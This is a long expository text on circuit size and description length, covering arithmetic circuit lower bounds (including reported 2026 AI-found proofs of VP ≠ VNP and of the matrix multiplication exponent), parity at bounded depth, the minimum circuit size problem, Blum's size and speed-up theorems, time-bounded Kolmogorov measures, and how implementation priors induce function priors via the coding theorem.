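The natural implementation here is an arithmetic circuit, whose gates add and multiply polynomials instead of combining bits. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. He stated this as a difference between two classes, VP and VNP, which *When Are Monomial Symmetric Polynomials Hard?* (2026) defines formally. VP contains the families of polynomials of moderate degree that have circuits of polynomial size. VNP contains the families obtained by taking a family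 in VP with some extra variables and summing its values over every setting of those variables to 0 or 1. For the permanent, the extra variables can mark positions in the matrix, and the polynomial being summed equals the product of the marked entries if each row and column has exactly one mark, and 0 otherwise.

Valiant also proved that every polynomial family in VNP can be obtained from the permanent of an at most polynomially larger matrix by replacing the matrix entries with variables and constants. The only condition, stated in *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* (2026), is that the number system must not have characteristic 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. (In characteristic 2, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.) Polynomial-size circuits for the permanent would therefore give polynomial-size circuits for everything in VNP, so VP ≠ VNP exactly when the permanent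 has no such circuits.

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports. Both come with formal proofs in Lean, a system for checking mathematics by computer. An internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's 70-page proof, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. It shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the m × m permanent grows faster than any polynomial in m. kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* adds that the bound also holds for circuits that only approximate the permanent, and that Claude proved a similar bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field, including those of characteristic 2. As recently as August 2026, the result that most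 excited Aaronson in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* was a new lower bound for the permanent of order m² log log m, which is only slightly more than the m² entries in the matrix.

The theorem doesn't imply the same for Boolean circuits. An arithmetic circuit has to produce the correct polynomial, with the matrix entries as symbols, while a Boolean circuit that computes the permanent of matrices of zeros and ones only has to output the right bits and may inspect individual bits to do so. The known implication goes from Boolean to arithmetic. As *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) explains, if Boolean circuits of polynomial size can't solve every problem in PP, a class of problems decided by majority vote over exponentially many possibilities, then VP and VNP differ, at least for circuits whose only built-in constants are 1 and −1.

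### Matrix multiplication

The second natural function is the product of two n × n matrices, whose entry in row i and column j is the sum of a_ik·b_kj over k. Computing every entry directly from this sum takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices takes about n^2.81 operations. The *matrix multiplication exponent* ω is the smallest number such that, for every x above it, some method needs at most a constant times n^x operations. By 2024 researchers had shown that ω is below 2.372. It can't be less than 2, since the product has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

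OpenAI proved that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is 9/4. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* traces the upper bound to a paper of October 2026 and the lower bound to one of 24 November, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* gives the lower bound as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for any arithmetic circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices. Additions are not counted, nor are multiplications and divisions by constants. For n = 1,000 the bound is about 2.8 million, compared with a million output entries and a billion multiplications in the textbook method. The smallest possible number for n = 1,000 remains unknown, because the matching upper bound describes growth for large n.

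The proof uses a different problem, checking a list for duplicates, which can be done by sorting the list with a network of comparisons and then comparing neighbours. By Kasanmascheff's account, an exponent below 9/4 would supply algebraic identities for compressing many such networks into one, and the result would be smaller than a lower bound for checking duplicates. In this argument, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed a lower bound of n·(log n)^a gates, for some a > 0, on Boolean circuits for the duplicates problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* describes it as the first bound to grow faster than linearly for general circuits on a problem of this kind.

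A function's definition can be a poor guide to the size of its smallest circuit. Computing a determinant directly from its formula can take billions of steps when a few thousand would suffice, but no comparably small circuit is known for the permanent, whose formula is nearly identical. For matrix multiplication, the best known circuits are much smaller than the one that follows the definition, but they still have more gates than the output has entries.

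### Parity and limited depth

The smallest circuit also depends on what kinds of circuit are allowed. The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s. For 20 inputs, 19 XOR gates are enough, since each gate can combine the result so far with one more bit. If XOR gates aren't allowed, four AND, OR and NOT gates can replace each one, for a total of 76.

Depth matters much more. Suppose the circuit may have only two levels, a layer of ANDs that feed a single OR. Each AND can take any number of inputs, negated or not. If an AND leaves out an input and outputs 1 on some string, it also outputs 1 when that input is flipped. Flipping one bit always changes the parity, so the circuit would be wrong on one of the two strings. Each AND must therefore involve all 20 inputs and can detect only one string. Half of the 2^20 strings have odd parity, so the circuit needs 524,288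 ANDs.

Adding a third level of gates makes the circuit much smaller. The inputs are split into five blocks of four. The parity of each block is an AND of eight ORs, and so is its opposite, so the five blocks need 80 ORs. Sixteen ANDs cover the ways in which an odd number of blocks can have odd parity, and the AND for each block merges into these. A final OR joins the sixteen ANDs, bringing the total to 97 gates.

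Even so, no fixed number of levels keeps the circuit small as n grows. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that a depth-d circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates to compute the parity of n bits, where c > 0 depends only on d. At depth 3 the exponent grows like √n, which matches the circuit that splits the inputs into √n blocks. Håstad's method sets most of the inputs to random values. With high probability, this simplifies the bottom two layers enough to exchange their ANDs and ORs, merge one layer with the layer above, and reduce the depth by one. The circuit must still compute the parity of the remaining inputs, or its opposite. Repeating this on a circuit with too few gates would leave a very shallow circuit that computes parity on many inputs, which the two-level argument rules out.

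*Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity* records a similar result that predates the November proofs: the permanent has no polynomial-size arithmetic circuits of constant depth over any field.

The choice of gates changes the minimum circuit size by at most a factor of about four in general circuits, much as the choice of language shifts K by a constant. Limiting the depth can raise the minimum size from linear to exponential. A claim that a function is "simple" because it has a small circuit is therefore incomplete without the depth.

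### Finding the smallest circuit

The *minimum circuit size problem* is to decide, given a truth table and a number s, whether any circuit with at most s gates computes the table. Since the input is the whole table, a method counts as fast if its running time is polynomial in 2^n.

The problem is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers can be checked quickly with the right evidence. Here the evidence is the circuit, which one can check by running it on every input and comparing its outputs with the table. Valentine Kabanets and Jin-Yi Cai showed in 2000 that no fast method can solve the problem if one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, exist. A fast method could distinguish pseudorandom functions, which have small circuits, from truly random ones, which by Shannon's argument almost certainly need large circuits.

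Nobody has proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, repeats a report that Leonid Levin delayed his 1973 founding paper on NP-completeness, hoping to include such a proof.

The obstacle to proving NP-hardness is the shortage of explicit hard functions. The usual proof would translate logical formulas into truth tables, so that a table has a small circuit exactly when its formula is satisfiable. A deterministic translation would therefore have to produce hard tables, meaning tables without small circuits, from unsatisfiable formulas. Kabanets and Cai showed that a translation of the usual kind would prove that some function computable in exponential time has no polynomial-size circuits, which is a major open problem. A randomised translation avoids this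 difficulty because random tables are hard.

Hirahara used randomness to prove NP-hardness for partial tables, in which some entries are blank and the circuit may output anything there. Finding the smallest circuit for a partial table is close to learning from examples, which also fix the function on only some inputs. His proof has to show that certain tables have no circuits of exponential size, which direct arguments about gates have failed to do. With almost no analysis of circuits, he shows that no short program comes close to computing the table. No small circuit can do it either, because a circuit of s gates has a description of O(s log s) bits.

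Restricted versions of the full-table problem are also NP-hard, including the one that asks for the smallest OR of ANDs. Rahul Ilango proved other hardness results assuming the exponential time hypothesis, which says that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem 3-SAT in subexponential time. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved this hypothesis in October 2026, so results that depend on it no longer give evidence of hardness. These include Ilango's theorem about formulas, which are circuits whose gates each feed at most one other gate. Hirahara's theorem doesn't use the hypothesis.

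For full tables and general circuits, the strongest results depend on other assumptions. In 2025 Hirahara and Ilango proved, under several strong assumptions from cryptography and complexity theory, that it is NP-hard even to estimate minimum circuit size to within a certain constant factor. Their translation takes slightly more than polynomial time. In *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) prove NP-hardness for a different problem, using only two assumptions and a randomised translation that runs in polynomial time. The input to their problem is a circuit instead of a table, and this circuit generates pairs (x, f(x)) in scrambled order, covering every x.

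One of their assumptions, that *indistinguishability obfuscators* exist, directly concerns the difference between a function and its implementations. Such an obfuscator rewrites a circuit into another that computes the same function. If two circuits of equal size compute the same function, no efficient test can determine which of them a rewritten circuit came from. The other assumption is that there is no best system for proving logical tautologies, meaning that for every system, another system has much shorter proofs of some tautologies. Because this assumption doesn't identify those other systems, Goldberg and colleagues can prove that a program for their translation exists but can't write it down.

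Nearly all known NP-hardness proofs relate two problems so that a solution of either can be converted into a solution of the other. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass showed in 2024 that, if obfuscators exist and NP problems have no fast randomised algorithms, no such proof can work for the version of the problem in which one need only separate functions with small circuits from those that need much larger ones. Whether the original problem is NP-hard was still open when Goldberg and colleagues wrote in June 2026, and no proof appears to have followed by early December. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (October 2026) reports that the same question is open for the corresponding problem about programs, which is to decide whether a program of a given length can print a given string within a given time.

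## What does limiting the language or the running time cost?

The short program for a hard function of 20 bits searches through an astronomical number of tables. It can be short because its language allows searches of any length and K doesn't count running time. Limiting either the language or the running time can make the shortest description of a function enormously longer.

### Languages in which every program halts

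Some programming languages guarantee that every program halts on every input, usually by making each loop count down from a number fixed when the loop starts. *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) discusses one such language, Gödel's T, and takes the greatest common divisor as an example. An ordinary program can subtract the smaller of two positive numbers from the larger until they are equal, so 48 and 36 become 12 and 36, then 12 and 24, then 12 and 12. With countdown loops, the programmer must first find a number of rounds that is large enough. The sum of the two numbers is large enough, because each subtraction lowers it by at least 1. For 48 and 36, the loop runs 84 rounds, of which 81 do nothing.

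No language in which every program halts can interpret itself. Suppose such a language L had a program I(p, x) that returns the output of any L program p on input x. Then D(p) = I(p, p) + 1 would also be an L program, and running D on its own text would give D(D) = D(D) + 1. In a general language there is no contradiction, because D(D) can run forever.

A general language U can interpret a limited language L, so K_U(f) ≤ K_L(f) + c, as in the invariance theorem. The reverse bound, K_L(f) ≤ K_U(f) + c, fails because an interpreter for U can't be written in L.

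### Blum's size theorem

Manuel Blum showed in 1967 how badly it fails. Let L be any language in which every program halts and which can at least add 1 and pick the larger of two numbers. Let g be any computable growth rate, such as g(k) = 2^(2^k). Then L can compute some function f for which

K_L(f) > g(K_U(f)).

The proof is short. For a number N, define

f_N(x) = 1 + max { p(x) : p is an L program of length at most N }.

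f_N(x) is larger than the output of each of these programs, so none of them computes f_N, and K_L(f_N) > N. A program in U can compute f_N by interpreting the L programs one after another, and it always halts because the L programs do. It needs only a fixed number of bits plus a description of N.

Let N = g(k), where g never decreases. The U program can contain k and a program for g instead of N, so its length is at most 2·log2(k) + c. For large k this is less than k, so g(K_U(f_N)) ≤ g(k) = N < K_L(f_N).

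The Python expression `9**9**9` has seven characters and equals a number with about 370 million digits. If the rest of the Python program, including the interpreter for L, takes 10,000 characters, then 10,007 characters describe a function whose shortest L program is more than `9**9**9` bits long.

L can still express f_N. There are finitely many L programs of length at most N, so one could combine them all into a single L program that takes the maximum of their outputs and adds 1. That program has at most roughly N·2^(N+1) bits. The short description of f_N can't be written in L because it relies on an interpreter for L.

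*Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* traces the gap to proofs of termination. In a language like T, the code itself must contain a proof that it halts, which can be long. A general language leaves the proof to the programmer. For example, the Collatz procedure halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. This takes a few lines in a general language, but a version in T would need a bound on the number of rounds. When the essay appeared, mathematicians had failed for decades to prove that the procedure always stops. Storing the proof alongside the code, as the proof system NuPRL does, keeps a long proof from lengthening or slowing the program.

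Hartmanis and Hopcroft's *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity* states the result for any list of programs that a computer can generate. One argument for infinite lists uses the fact that a program can refer to its own text. A program can measure its own length ℓ, search the list for an entry longer than g(ℓ), and then do whatever that entry does. The two compute the same function, and the entry is longer by the required amount. This also works for the list of L programs that are the shortest for their functions. A computer can generate that list because it can confirm that a program is a shortest one by finding, for each shorter program, an input on which the two differ.

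Around 1970 Robert Constable and Allan Borodin took up the question of how program length in such languages trades off against running time. The short general program doesn't have to be slow on most inputs. Number the L programs of length at most N from 0 upwards, and let h(x) be 1 if program x outputs 0 on input x, and 0 otherwise. Then h differs from program x at input x, so K_L(h) > N. But h(x) = 0 whenever x is at least 2^(N+1), and a short program in U can check for that first, so it is fast on all but finitely many inputs. (If N is `9**9**9`, those finitely many inputs include every number that anyone will ever type.)

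### Networks of a fixed size

A circuit or a feedforward network also always halts, after the same number of steps on every input. If the number of inputs can grow, the gap is as unlimited as in Blum's theorem. For any chosen g, a short program can set the number of inputs so high (a few characters are enough for `9**9**9`) that the search for a hard table describes a function whose smallest circuit is larger than g allows. If the number of inputs is fixed at 20, the gap is limited, because about 262,000 gates are enough for any function of 20 bits.

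The theorem has no direct counterpart for a single architecture, because every setting of the weights takes the same number of bits, so no function in the architecture needs a longer implementation than another. If each weight has finitely many possible values, the diagonal argument instead shows that the architecture can't compute some functions with short descriptions, such as "one plus the largest output of any setting of the weights for a given input". A low K(f) therefore doesn't guarantee that a given network can represent f, let alone that training will find it.

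These limits apply to a single pass through the network. A language model that takes its own output as input until it emits a stop signal has no fixed number of steps.

### Adding time to length

Instead of restricting the language, one can keep a general language and charge for running time. Leonid Levin's measure Kt adds the logarithm of the time to the length of the program:

Kt(x) = min { length(p) + log2(t) : U(p) prints x within t steps }.

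The logarithm suits a search because allowing one more bit of program doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the time limit doubles the work on each program, so either change doubles the total work. A search in order of Kt finds x after 2^Kt(x) steps, up to smaller factors. Unlike K, Kt is computable, because a program that stores x gives an upper bound on Kt(x), and this bound limits the program lengths and running times to search.

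Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, illustrate the difference between K and Kt with prime numbers. The fastest deterministic method known at the time takes about 2^(n/2) steps to produce a prime of n bits. That prime has K of order log n, since the method and n determine it, but the known upper bound on its Kt is about n/2. For n = 1,000, the running time alone adds about 500 bits to the bound. Primes with a lower Kt would give a faster method, because one could search through candidates in order of Kt and test each one.

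The hard function of 20 bits loses its advantage in the same way. Before the search program accepts a table, it has to compare it with about 2^1,012,419 lists of gates. The logarithm of its running time is therefore over a million, about as much as it costs to store the table. (Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior turns a similar charge for time into a probability distribution.)

A different approach is to fix a time limit in advance, such as n³ steps for a string of n bits, and measure the length of the shortest program that produces the string within that limit. Lu and Oliveira report a theorem of Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass that this length is hard to estimate for random strings exactly when one-way functions exist. The length depends heavily on the choice of universal machine, though, because a program that just meets the limit on one machine may miss it on another, where the shortest program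 that meets it may be far longer.

### KT and circuit size

Printing a table of 2^n entries takes at least 2^n steps, even for a function as easy as parity. A measure meant to track circuits should charge only for computing the function on one input. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, define such a measure, KT, in which a description d only has to let the machine find any single entry of the table:

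KT(x) = min { length(d) + t : given d and any position i, U determines entry i of x within t steps }.

This measure counts the running time t itself rather than its logarithm. The machine can jump to any part of the description d without reading the rest, so t can be much smaller than the length of d.

Allender and colleagues proved that KT and minimum circuit size bound each other polynomially. If x is the truth table of a function of n bits and size(x) is the size of its smallest circuit, then for some constant c

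size(x) ≤ c·KT(x)²·(KT(x)² + n),

KT(x) ≤ c·size(x)²·(log size(x) + log n).

For the first inequality, suppose a description of at most m bits lets the machine answer in m steps. A circuit can simulate those m steps with on the order of m(m² + n) connections. Where the machine looks up a bit of the description, the circuit uses a small sub-circuit with the description wired in. These sub-circuits multiply the size by another factor of order m. For the second inequality, the description is a list of the circuit's gates, which the machine evaluates one by one.

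Size here means the number of connections. The second inequality needs a correction. Allender and van Melkebeek, in *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size*, credit a reader with noticing that a circuit of constant size can compute a table of zeros of any length. KT can't stay constant as the table grows, because the description also has to determine where the table ends. The inequality holds if the size includes the input gates, so that a circuit with n inputs has size at least n.

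The bounds are too loose to be useful for small functions. Even with c = 1, a minimum circuit size of 30,000 only guarantees that KT is at least 13 when n = 20. The bounds are more useful for comparing growth rates as n increases. If the minimum circuit size grows exponentially with n, so does KT, and if KT grows polynomially, so does the minimum circuit size.

A second theorem explains the gap between K and circuit size. Allender and colleagues show that if the machine in the definition of KT could also find out immediately whether any given program halts, KT would match K, up to modest factors and a term for the length of the table. Their inequalities also hold for circuits with the same ability, so K(f) is roughly the size of the smallest circuit for f that may contain gates for the halting problem. Kt corresponds in the same way to circuits with gates for one of the hardest problems solvable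 in time 2^(cm) on inputs of m bits. The hard function of 20 bits needs so many ordinary gates because they have to replace an extremely long computation, whose running time K doesn't count.

Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, considers this correspondence together with Liu and Pass's theorem and asks whether a common principle underlies both, perhaps one that would need a new axiom. That is still a research programme, and the inequalities don't depend on it.

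Charles Bennett's *logical depth* (1988) keeps program length and running time separate. In its simplest version, the depth of a string is the shortest running time of any program that prints it and is at most s bits longer than the shortest such program, where s is a chosen margin. A string of zeros is shallow because a short, fast program prints it. A random string is also shallow because its shortest program does little more than print a stored copy. Deep strings have short programs that take a long time to run, and the hard table of 20 bits seems to be one.

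### Functions with no fastest program

K(f) always exists, because any collection of program lengths has a smallest member. Running times are harder to compare, because one program may be faster than another on some inputs and slower on others. Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program even if one ignores finitely many inputs and allows a generous margin.

van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, states the theorem as follows. For any computable function R with R(t) > t, there is a computable function f such that every program for f has a rival with R(rival's time) < program's time on all but finitely many inputs. Weisstein, in *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem*, gives an example with yes-or-no answers: if some program takes T(x) steps, another takes on the order of log T(x). That one has a faster rival in turn, and so on without end. The running time on any single input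 can't fall forever, but each new program may start to win only at a larger input than the last.

The proof by van Emde Boas starts with a running time T that grows extremely fast. It numbers all programs and allows program j at most T(x − j) steps on each input x from j onwards. The value f(x) is 1 plus the largest output of the programs among 0 to x that finish within their allowance for the first time on input x, or 1 if there are none. Any program that ever finishes within its allowance therefore gives a wrong answer for f, so a program j that computes f must take more than T(x − j) steps on every input x from j onwards.

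A direct calculation of f is slow because it has to run program 0 for up to T(x) steps. But each program affects f at most once, so programs 0 to j have no further effect beyond some input. A new program can store the values of f up to that input in a table and skip programs 0 to j on larger inputs. It then takes little more than T(x − j − 1) steps, and T grows so fast that this is smaller than T(x − j) by the margin R.

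Hartmanis and Hopcroft point out that the theorem has an odd consequence for hardware. However much faster one computer is than another, for any program that computes f on the fast machine, some other program computes f on the slow machine in less time on all large enough inputs.

Blum also proved that no algorithm can turn every program for such a function into a faster one. In the construction above, building the faster program requires knowing which of programs 0 to j will ever finish within their allowance. If the faster program stores only how many will, there are at most j + 2 candidates for it, but no general method can identify the right one.

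### Faster but longer

If the faster program uses a table, it is fast on nearly all inputs, but nobody can predict how long the table must be. If it uses a count, it is short, but it keeps doing the slow calculations until it has found every program included in the count, and nobody can predict when that will be. Van Emde Boas remarks that a program that becomes faster only beyond inputs of 10^1000 has no practical value.

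*On size vs. efficiency for programs admitting speed-ups* (Helm and Young, 1971) constructs functions for which every program has a much faster alternative, but no computable function of the original program's length bounds how long the faster one may have to be. In van Emde Boas's version, "much faster" means that on all but finitely many inputs x, the new program handles x + 1 in less time than the old one needs for x. Blum's basic construction isn't enough for this result, because its short list of candidates bounds the length of the faster program.

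A program may be both short and fast if it can check its answers. *Does Program Size Matter?* (2014) considers factoring, where a program can check an answer by multiplying the proposed factors and testing that they are prime. If some huge program factors numbers in polynomial time, then a short program does too. The short program tries out small programs in order, discards those that fail its tests, and checks the answer of the first one left. If the answer is wrong, it takes as long as necessary to find the right one. Eventually it settles on a program that works, and from then on it is about as fast as that program.

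Because the program is huge, the search may take an astronomical time to reach it. The method also requires a way to check every answer. For the satisfiability of logical formulas, a program can easily confirm "yes" by checking an assignment, but no comparably easy check for "no" is known. If a polynomial-time method for satisfiability exists, the same short search would still make finitely many mistakes, and correcting them could require a huge table.

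## How does a prior over implementations become a prior over functions?

Anyone who draws an implementation at random also draws a function, namely whatever that implementation computes. Suppose the draw follows an implementation prior, which gives every program, circuit or setting of the weights θ a probability P(θ) before any data arrive. The probability of ending up with a function f is then the total probability of its implementation set:

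P(f) = Σ P(θ), summed over every θ that computes f.

These totals make up the function prior. If the implementations are the 2^N strings of N bits, all equally likely, then P(f) is the size of f's implementation set divided by 2^N. Taking logarithms gives

−log2 P(f) = N − log2(size of the implementation set).

Writing down an implementation takes N bits, but log2(size) of them make no difference to the function, where size is the number of implementations that compute it. A function therefore has a high probability if most of the bits can vary without changing the function.

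### A unit with 27 settings

A threshold unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, is small enough to work through completely. It outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above 0, and 0 otherwise. If w1, w2 and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. The sum equals b for input 00, w2 + b for 01, w1 + b for 10, and w1 + w2 + b for 11, so checking which of these four numbers are positive gives the truth table.

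| Function | Settings | P(f) | −log2 P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0 | 12 | 44.4% | 1.17 |
| Constant 1 | 4 | 14.8% | 2.75 |
| Each of eleven others: x1, x2, their negations, AND, OR, NOR, and the ANDs and ORs with one input negated | 1 | 3.7% | 4.75 |
| XOR, XNOR, NAND | 0 | 0 | infinite |

Constant 0 is common because eight of the nine weight settings with b = −1 compute it. With that bias, none of the four sums exceeds 0 unless w1 = w2 = 1. The other four settings that compute constant 0 have b = 0 and no positive weight.

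XOR and XNOR are missing because no single threshold unit can compute them. NAND is missing only because of the values allowed here, since w1 = w2 = −1 with b = 2 would compute it. AND has a setting and NAND has none because of the allowed values and the threshold rule, not because of anything about the two functions. If the unit output 1 when the sum was *at least* 0, NAND would have a setting and AND would have none, while constant 1 would have twelve settings and constant 0 would have four.

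The probabilities also depend on how one draws the settings. If each number is 0 with probability 1/2, and −1 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, the probability of constant 0 rises from 44% to 52%. XOR has probability zero under every prior because no setting implements it.

### Padding

A uniform prior over strings can strongly favor some functions over others. In the language that Buzaglo and colleagues imagine, the machine ignores everything after the first "END". A small version shows how the preference arises. Suppose that strings have six bits and 11 marks the end. The possible descriptions are 11, 011, two of four bits, three of five bits and five of six bits. Suppose also that 11 describes constant 0 and the other eleven describe eleven other functions.

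Of the 64 strings, 16 begin with 11, the description of constant 0, and eight begin with 011, but only one matches each six-bit description. Another 21 strings contain no marker, and by the convention of Buzaglo and colleagues they also compute constant 0. Under a uniform draw, constant 0 therefore has probability 37/64, the function with the three-bit description has probability 1/8, and the functions with six-bit descriptions have probability 1/64 each. In general, a function with an L-bit description has probability at least 2^(−L), however long the padded strings are.

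If valid strings must stop at the marker, only twelve strings remain, and a uniform draw gives each function probability 1/12. Weighting each L-bit description by 2^(−L) restores the preference for short descriptions. The preference then comes from the prior over implementations, whereas in the padded language it comes from the map from strings to functions.

Buzaglo and colleagues draw a practical conclusion about the popular rule of choosing the most probable hypothesis that fits the data. In the padded language, this rule works well if the hypotheses are functions, but it is useless if they are strings, since all 64 strings are equally probable.

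*Algorithmic Temperature Induced by Adopted Regular Universal Turing Machine* (Imafuku, 2025) divides each program into a core, which determines the output, and padding, which doesn't affect it. The faster the number of possible paddings grows with length, the more strongly a uniform draw over programs favours short cores. If there are about μ^k paddings of length k, and the draw is uniform over all programs up to some very large total length, each extra bit in a core divides its probability by μ. With unrestricted binary padding, μ is 2, so a core that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less likely to be drawn. If the padding must not contain two 1s in a row, μ is about 1.618, and the longer core is about 123 times less likely. If the padding may contain only zeros, there is just one padding of each length, and in the limit a core's length doesn't affect its probability.

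These factors compare two individual cores. A function can have many cores, some with dead code of their own, and its probability comes from summing over all of them. When μ is below 2, this sum can be infinite, and Imafuku has to assume that the ratios between outputs still converge.

### What data about behaviour can change

Every implementation prior splits into two factors. If θ computes f, then

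P(θ) = P(f) · P(θ | f),

where P(θ | f) is θ's share of f's total probability. In the threshold unit, each of the twelve settings for constant 0 has a share of 1/12, and 12/27 · 1/12 = 1/27.

Suppose the data D consist only of outputs observed on some inputs. All implementations of f give the same outputs, so they fit D equally well, and Bayes' rule multiplies all their probabilities by the same number. It follows that

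P(θ | D) = P(f | D) · P(θ | f).

The data can raise or lower the probability of f, but they leave each implementation's share of it exactly as it was.

For example, suppose we observe that the threshold unit outputs 0 on the inputs 00 and 11. Fourteen settings fit these observations. Twelve of them compute constant 0, and the other two compute different functions, each of which outputs 1 on a single input. The probability of constant 0 rises from 44% to 86%. But eight of the twelve settings for constant 0 have b = −1, so if the function is constant 0, the odds are two to one that b is −1, both before and after the observations. Seeing the whole truth table wouldn't change these odds. Similarly, if Block's lookup table and his particle simulator gave the same reply to everything, no conversation could shift the odds between them.

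This depends on what counts as output. Someone who times the machine or reads its internal states has data about the implementation, and that data can change P(θ | f). The argument also assumes that the learner follows Bayes' rule, but gradient descent may not.

For a learner of this kind, one can say how many examples are enough using P(f) alone. Buzaglo and colleagues analyse guess-and-check, which draws random implementations until one fits all the training data. If f is the true function, about 1/P(f) draws will usually hit it, so the learner in effect chooses among about 1/P(f) functions drawn without looking at the data. A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, so for large N it is unlikely that any bad function in this list survives. For functions with yes-or-no outputs, they prove that the chosen function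 is wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N > (ln(1/P(f)) + 3·ln(2/δ)) / ε.

If P(f) is 2^(−100), about 800 examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 95% confidence. The number of bits in an implementation doesn't appear in the formula.

### Solomonoff's prior and the coding theorem

In Solomonoff's theory of induction, the implementations are programs for a universal machine, and a program of L bits has weight 2^(−L). This is the probability that the machine would read that program from a tape of coin flips. No program may be the beginning of another, because the machine has to detect where each program ends. A tape can therefore start with at most one program, so the weights add up to at most 1, which is *Kraft's inequality*.

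The total weight of a finite string x, such as the truth table of a function, is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over every program p that prints x.

*Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) describes this sum as the probability that the machine outputs x when fair coin flips supply its program.

The shortest program alone contributes 2^(−K(x)), so m(x) is at least that large. Since x also has infinitely many longer programs, one might expect their combined weight to be much greater for some strings. Leonid Levin proved that it never is. For some constant c and every x,

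2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c·2^(−K(x)).

This is the *coding theorem*. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also cites independent work by Gregory Chaitin, who credited Nicholas Pippenger. K here is defined over programs that mark their own end, which can be slightly longer than other programs.

To prove the upper bound, one has to turn a large total weight into a single short program. *The Coding Theorem: A Link between Complexity and Probability* gives an elementary proof along these lines:

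1. Run all programs in parallel. For each string, keep a running total of the weights of the programs that have printed it so far.
2. Whenever the running total of x first reaches 2^(−k) for a new whole number k, assign x a codeword of k + 1 bits. If the total passes several of these thresholds at once, use only the highest.
3. Choose the codewords so that none is the beginning of another.
4. To decode a codeword, repeat the whole process until it assigns that codeword, and print the string that receives it.

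Suppose the programs that print x have a total weight of 0.2. The highest threshold that x reaches is 1/8, so its shortest codeword has four bits. In general, the shortest codeword has fewer than −log2 m(x) + 2 bits. The decoder is the same for every x, so it adds a constant to the length of the program. Therefore K(x) ≤ −log2 m(x) + constant.

The third step works because there are always enough unused tapes for the next codeword. A codeword of L bits uses a fraction 2^(−L) of all possible tapes. Because the codewords for x have different lengths, their total share is at most twice that of the shortest one, and this total is no more than m(x). The codewords for all strings therefore fit within the available tapes. They must also be chosen one at a time, without knowing which lengths will come later. This can be done by keeping a stock of unused tape beginnings and splitting one whenever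 none of the right length is left.

The theorem also implies that at most c·2^j programs of length K(x) + j print x, about as many as j bits of padding could produce. In the notation of the last section, the shortest program's share of f's probability, P(θ | f), is at least 1/c for every function with a finite table. Under this prior, preferring short programs is therefore nearly the same as preferring simple functions.

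This approximation can be loose, though, because the constant c depends on the machine and grows exponentially with the length of the decoder. If the decoder takes 1,000 bits, the proof allows c to be about 2^1,000. The theorem is therefore informative about tables whose complexities differ by many thousands of bits, but not by a few dozen.

### Sets that a machine lists forever

The proof relies on programs that halt. Once a program has printed x and stopped, its weight counts permanently toward x. If the output is infinite, we can't be certain at any finite stage of the computation which output the program's weight should count toward.

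Consider a machine that lists the members of a set S of whole numbers, possibly printing forever. (A function with infinitely many inputs can be treated as such a set by coding each input-output pair as a number.) Let R(S) be the probability that a random input tape makes the machine list exactly S, and let D(S) be the length of the shortest input that does so. Robert Solovay proved in the 1970s that D(S) is at most 3·log2(1/R(S)), plus a term that grows much more slowly. For finite sets, his method reduces the factor of 3 to 2. *Enumerating Complexity Revisited* (Shekhovtsov, Vereshchagin and Zakharov, 2023) proves the bound with a factor of 2 for all sets.

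The best possible constant lies between 1 and 2, but its exact value is unknown. If random tapes list S with probability 2^(−100), then S has a description of about 200 bits. If the shortest description of some such set were 200 bits long, it would contribute only about 2^(−100) of the total weight. The analogue of the coding theorem, with a constant of 1, would rule this out.

The problem reduces to a game between Alice and Bob. The board is the collection of all finite sets of whole numbers. A piece can move only to a larger set that contains its current one, since a machine can't take back a number it has printed. Bob moves a swarm of ants, which represents the random tapes and can be divided as finely as he likes. Alice moves a limited number of cats, each representing a short description. All pieces start at the empty set. Alice wins if, after each of her moves, every set that holds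 at least a fraction ε of the ants also holds a cat.

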